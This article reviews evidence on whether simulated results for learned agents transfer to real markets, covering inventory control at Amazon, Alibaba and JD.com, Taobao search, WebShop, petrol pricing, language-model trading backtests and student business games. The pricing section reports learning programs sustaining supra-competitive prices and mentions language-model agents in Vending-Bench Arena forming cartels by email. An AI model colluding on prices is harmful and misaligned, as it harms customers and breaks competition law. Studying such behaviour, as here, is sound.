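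In a simulated test on 19 later weeks, the program earned about 21% more than a standard rule that sets a target stock level from forecast demand. Amazon then ran a 26-week live trial that randomly assigned 10,000 products to either the program or Amazon's existing system. The program cut inventory by about 12% with no measurable change in revenue.

Holding less stock for the same revenue is an improvement, but the simulated gain was in reward, meaning sales revenue minus the cost of new stock. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports further results from the same trial, with no significant change in reward. The paper's two later trials detected gains as small as 2.7%, so a gain near 21% would probably have shown up in this one.

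Supplier deliveries may explain part of the shortfall. Madeka and colleagues had warned that suppliers in their simulator always delivered orders in full. The 2023 work replaced this assumption with a model of how much of an order arrives and when, based on real purchase orders for 250,000 products. A second program, trained with this model, learned to order more from suppliers that often deliver too little. The table gives both programs' simulated gains under the new delivery model.

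| Ordering program | Simulated gain in reward over a standard rule | Live gain in reward over the existing system |
|---|---|---|
| First, trained on full deliveries | 9.6% | none detected |
| Second, trained on realistic deliveries | 17.8% | 3.5% and 2.7% in two trials |

The simulation ranked the two programs correctly, as far as separate trials can show, but the second program's real gain was a fifth or less of its simulated gain. Part of that drop may come from a tougher comparison, since the existing system was more sophisticated than the standard rule. A manager could have relied on the simulation to choose between the programs, but would have greatly overestimated the gain by budgeting for an extra 17.8%.

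In the most recent check, *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulator of this kind with two live deployments, one covering about 20,000 products for a year and the other about 100,000 products for three months. Even when the simulator was given the demand that actually occurred, its weekly figure for total incoming stock was off by an average of 13.2% in the first deployment and 11.8% in the second.

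In the year-long deployment, simulated sales of individual products closely matched real sales, but simulated orders for them matched real orders poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the live system may have changed the program's orders to fit practical limits that the simulator leaves out. If so, the software around the program altered its behaviour, much as a harness alters a language model's.

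The year-long deployment assigned products to the new policy at random, so Wang and colleagues could test replay's assumption that orders don't affect demand. If the assumption is true, demand should be the same in both groups. They found small but statistically significant differences in both demand and delivery times. The assumption is therefore only approximately true, even at a retailer whose customers never see the warehouse.

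The researchers also trained two copies of a forecasting model to predict incoming stock, one on simulations of the new ordering policy and the other on real records of earlier policies. The copy trained on simulations was more accurate in both deployments. In the larger one, its average error two weeks ahead was 15.3%, compared with 27.8% for the other copy. A good simulation of a new policy can therefore be a better guide than real records of old ones. Correcting the forecasts with live results, starting after the first four weeks, reduced the error three weeks ahead from 9.4% to 6.9%.

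### Stock control at Alibaba and JD.com

Alibaba went further and handed a learned policy all the stock it manages on its Tmall marketplace. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a program that learns a target stock level for each product and orders the difference:

order = max(target − stock on hand or on its way, 0)

This form builds in the sensible rule that a product with plenty of stock gets a small order or none. The program trained on replayed 90-day histories in which deliveries always took the expected time. Real delivery times vary, but Xie and colleagues report that the simplification was worthwhile because the program trained better.

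Alibaba's first live test, in July 2024, covered a tenth of its imported products. Compared with the others, these products sold out slightly less often, and their stock sat in the warehouse for 9.53 fewer days. But the company had picked products with serious stock problems, and some of these problems would probably have eased anyway.

In April 2025 the program took over all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Few products were left for comparison, so Alibaba simulated what the old system would have done with that month's actual delivery times. Stock moved one day faster than in the simulation for imported products and two days faster for domestic ones, with no clear change in how often products sold out. These smaller gains are more believable than the pilot's, but Alibaba calculated them by comparing real results with simulated ones, so any error in the simulator affects them directly.

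By October 2025 the program managed more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this with earlier inventory research, which it describes as limited to benchmarks. That description omits Amazon's live trials, which are stronger evidence than Alibaba's because Amazon assigned products at random.

At JD.com, the live results were better than the simulated ones. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (*ORPR*, 2025) tested their ordering model on historical data for 5,319 snack products, then let it manage 331 of them for 30 days in September 2025.

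| Measure, compared with JD.com's existing system | Historical data | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Time that stock is held | 1.73 days shorter | 5.27 days shorter |
| Cost of holding stock | 7.0% lower | 30.0% lower |

The test on historical data therefore appeared to underestimate the model. But managers chose the products for the live test, and Zhao and colleagues matched them with similar products instead of assigning products to the two groups at random. They also compared each group's holding costs with those of the previous September, when the old system managed both groups. Costs had since risen by 22.05% for the comparison group and 3.7% for the test group. On those figures, the model's products cost about 15% less to hold than they would have if their costs had risen as fast as the comparison group's. That is half the headline saving, but twice the saving in the test on historical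 data.

### Online shoppers, real and simulated

Search results are harder to simulate than stock orders because shoppers see them and respond. If a customer saw ten red coats and left, the record doesn't show what the customer would have done if shown ten blue ones.

*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to solve this problem. It used hundreds of millions of customer records from Alibaba's Taobao marketplace to build simulated shoppers. Each simulated shopper looks at a page of results and then buys something, turns the page or leaves. A second program learns to distinguish simulated visits from real ones, while the shoppers learn to produce visits that it classifies as real.

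The researchers then trained a search strategy on these simulated shoppers and tried it on the real site, where it earned over 2% more revenue than a strategy trained conventionally on past data. That gain is valuable on a site of that size, but it doesn't show that the simulated shoppers behaved like real ones in general.

Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulation was most accurate when the new strategy resembled the old one. A powerful learning method could find strategies that did very well with simulated shoppers but badly with real ones, so the researchers limited the actions the strategy could take. This made the simulation more trustworthy but ruled out some improvements. Language-model agents in simulated shops are not limited in this way.

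*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that the strategy's actions in Virtual Taobao don't affect what a simulated shopper does in the next round. The shopper can't, for example, lose patience after several bad pages.

*WebShop* (2022) tested language-based shopping agents on a simulated shopping site. The agent receives a request, such as one for white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, and has to find a suitable product. The researchers also ran their trained agents on Amazon and eBay, where the scores were close to those in the simulation.

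The agent transferred better to Amazon than to eBay. eBay's range of products differed more from the simulated site's, and its search engine sometimes returned nothing for a long request. Both differences affect what the agent finds rather than how people respond to it. The agent doesn't have to negotiate, and its clicks don't change which product is right. WebShop is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn to buy things by training on a simulated site, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent can learn to sell them that way.

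### Pricing programs and German petrol stations

When several sellers use pricing programs, each program's price changes what the others learn. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied this with simple learning programs in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, but learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or making an agreement. When the researchers made one program cut its price, its rival also cut prices for a while before both returned to higher ones. Language-model agents in Vending-Bench Arena, by contrast, formed cartels by email.

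The closest real evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became available.

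Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station that expects less competition might buy the software but might have raised its prices even without it. To isolate the software's effect, the researchers used chain-wide decisions by company headquarters, which depend less on conditions around any one station.

Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In a 2020 version of the paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins in markets with just two stations increased only if both adopted it. If the software had worked by helping stations understand their customers better, stations without rivals should have gained too, so the pattern fits reduced competition much better.

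This supports the simulation's general finding that pricing programs can keep prices high when they face each other, but it doesn't confirm how they do it. The researchers inferred adoption from prices and didn't observe the software punishing a rival's price cut. Collusion could also happen through a software company that supplies several competitors, a possibility Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition".

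Another reason for doubt is that the simulated programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on their prices. A station that changed its price ten times a day would take about 137 years to complete 500,000 rounds. If the stations' software did learn to avoid competing, it must have learned faster, trained elsewhere first or started with better rules. The petrol evidence therefore confirms the simulated finding that prices rise, but not the mechanism or the size of the increase.

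### Trading on remembered prices

A small investor's order barely moves a share's price, so replaying past prices seems a good way to test a trading program. This test, called a backtest, counts what the program would have made. If the program is a language model, the prices must come from after its training data ends, because that data may otherwise include them. Amazon avoided the same problem by training its ordering program on earlier weeks and testing it on later ones.

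In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that language models could recall the exact values of major economic figures from their training period. Telling the models to ignore anything after a given date didn't prevent this. Hiding company names wasn't reliable either, since the models could often identify a company from a few clues.

Even a patchy memory can make a backtest look impressive. Suppose a model has no skill at forecasting but remembers what a share did on a fraction k of days, and guesses on the rest. Then

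share of correct predictions = k + (1 − k) × 0.5

If k is 10%, the model is right 55% of the time. For a share that moves up or down by 1% each day, that gives an average gain of 0.1% a day, or about 28% over a year of 250 trading days. Once the test moves past the model's training data, k falls to zero and so does the average gain. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that the high backtested returns of trading agents built on language models disappeared after the models' training data ended.

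Live trading avoids the memory problem, but it takes a long time to reveal skill. If an agent's skill beats the market by 5% a year and luck typically moves its annual result by 20% either way, it would take about (2 × 20 ÷ 5)² = 64 years to distinguish the skill from luck at the usual statistical standard. A contest lasting a few weeks can expose an agent that takes reckless risks, but it can't show which of several sensible agents is best.

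Like a backtest, a simulated shop built from public records could reward an agent for remembering past events. Business Arena draws its tariffs from outside records, so an agent that remembered when a tariff took effect could buy stock before the simulation gave it any warning, but it couldn't do that with next year's tariffs.

### Students who played business games

The oldest of these comparisons involve people. Business schools have long had students run simulated companies, and researchers have checked whether the best players later had better careers.

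*A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game* (Wolfe and Roberts, 1983) followed 142 final-year students. Each ran a company alone against seven others for ten weekly rounds, and the results counted for 55% of the course grade. Five years later, 82 of them answered a questionnaire about their careers.

Students who had ranked higher in the game tended to earn more. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.28, depending on how the researchers measured performance in the game. A correlation of 0.27 means that game rank accounts for about 7% of the variation in salaries. Of two former players picked at random, the one with the better game result would have the higher salary about 59% of the time. With only 82 replies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.46.

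The link with promotions was weaker and not statistically significant. When the researchers considered both grades and game earnings, grades in a student's main subject predicted salary better. Good students also tended to do well in the game, so game earnings may partly have measured general ability or hard work.

Other results are mixed. *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games* (Wolfe and Roberts, 1992) summarises a 1982 study by Norris and Snyder that found no relationship between game results and careers. That study used a simpler game, and the students played in teams, which makes it hard to tell how good each player was.

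In their own 1992 study, Wolfe and Roberts also used teams but had players rank their teammates on qualities such as leadership and influence. Among the 142 students who stayed in the study for five years, a combined measure of these rankings correlated at 0.22 with income and 0.32 with promotions. This suggests that watching people play can reveal something about them, but it doesn't show that the game's score is valid, because a highly ranked player's company could still have lost money.

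All these studies relied on what people reported about their own careers, and pay varies between occupations for reasons unrelated to skill. Few of the students in the 1992 study had reached middle management after five years, so most had little chance to use what the game taught. Career success is also a different outcome from a firm's profit. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about simulated business scores, because a score can reflect real ability and still poorly predict what a particular player will achieve.

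### What these cases suggest about running a whole firm

The cases differ in whether the agent's actions change the data, how quickly useful feedback arrives and how much freedom the agent has.

| Task | Do the agent's actions change the data? | Time to useful feedback | What the agent decides | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control | slightly | weeks | an order for each product | the direction of most gains, but not their size |
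| Search on Taobao | yes, because shoppers respond | minutes | which products to show | a gain over the conventional method |
| Shopping on WebShop | no | minutes | what to search for and choose | scores, roughly |
| Petrol pricing | yes, because rivals respond | unknown | a price | higher margins among competing adopters |
| Share trading | barely, for a small investor | many years | what to buy and sell | little, once memory no longer helps |
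| Business games | yes, because rivals respond | years | most of a company's decisions | a weak link with salary |

No single condition is enough to ensure that simulated results carry over to real markets. A small trader hardly affects prices, but an agent's memory of past prices can still make a backtest unreliable. Taobao's shoppers respond to what they see, but the simulation was still useful because the researchers had a huge number of records and kept the new strategy close to the old one.

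Running a firm combines tasks from several rows of the table. Restocking is the most likely to transfer, though a shop is less suited to replay than Amazon's warehouses. Customers can see how full a vending machine is and may buy less from a half-empty one, as in AutoVend. The agent's orders then change demand, so past sales can't show what a fuller machine would have sold. Pricing adds the elasticity problem, and in a negotiation the other side may change its behaviour with every message.

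A single shop also learns much more slowly than a large retailer. Amazon's first trial produced 260,000 results, one per product per week for 26 weeks. A shop with 50 products would produce 1,300 in the same time, all with the same location, staff and weather. For some decisions, such as signing a lease, it would have only one result.

Owners could make a simulation more reliable by giving the agent less freedom, as the Taobao researchers did. For instance, an owner could let the agent change prices by at most 10% and order no more than two weeks' normal sales of any product. The shop's own records would then cover most of what the agent could do, and the agent couldn't risk the business on a large order of metal cubes. However, these limits would also prevent it from discovering that customers would pay 50% more.

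Even a fairly accurate simulation can get profit badly wrong, because profit is usually a small difference between two large amounts. Suppose a simulated shop sells $10,000 of goods a month and has costs of $9,000. If real sales are 12% lower, about the size of the error in Amazon's simulated stock volumes, and costs stay the same, the shop loses $200 a month instead of making $1,000.

If a simulation misstates the profits of an agent and a simple restocking program by the same amount, the error cancels out when the two are compared, so the agent's simulated lead can be more reliable than either profit figure. Amazon made the same kind of comparison in its live trials, running the old and new systems side by side. The lead is also more useful to an owner who already has a restocking program, because it shows whether switching to an agent is worth the agent's fees.
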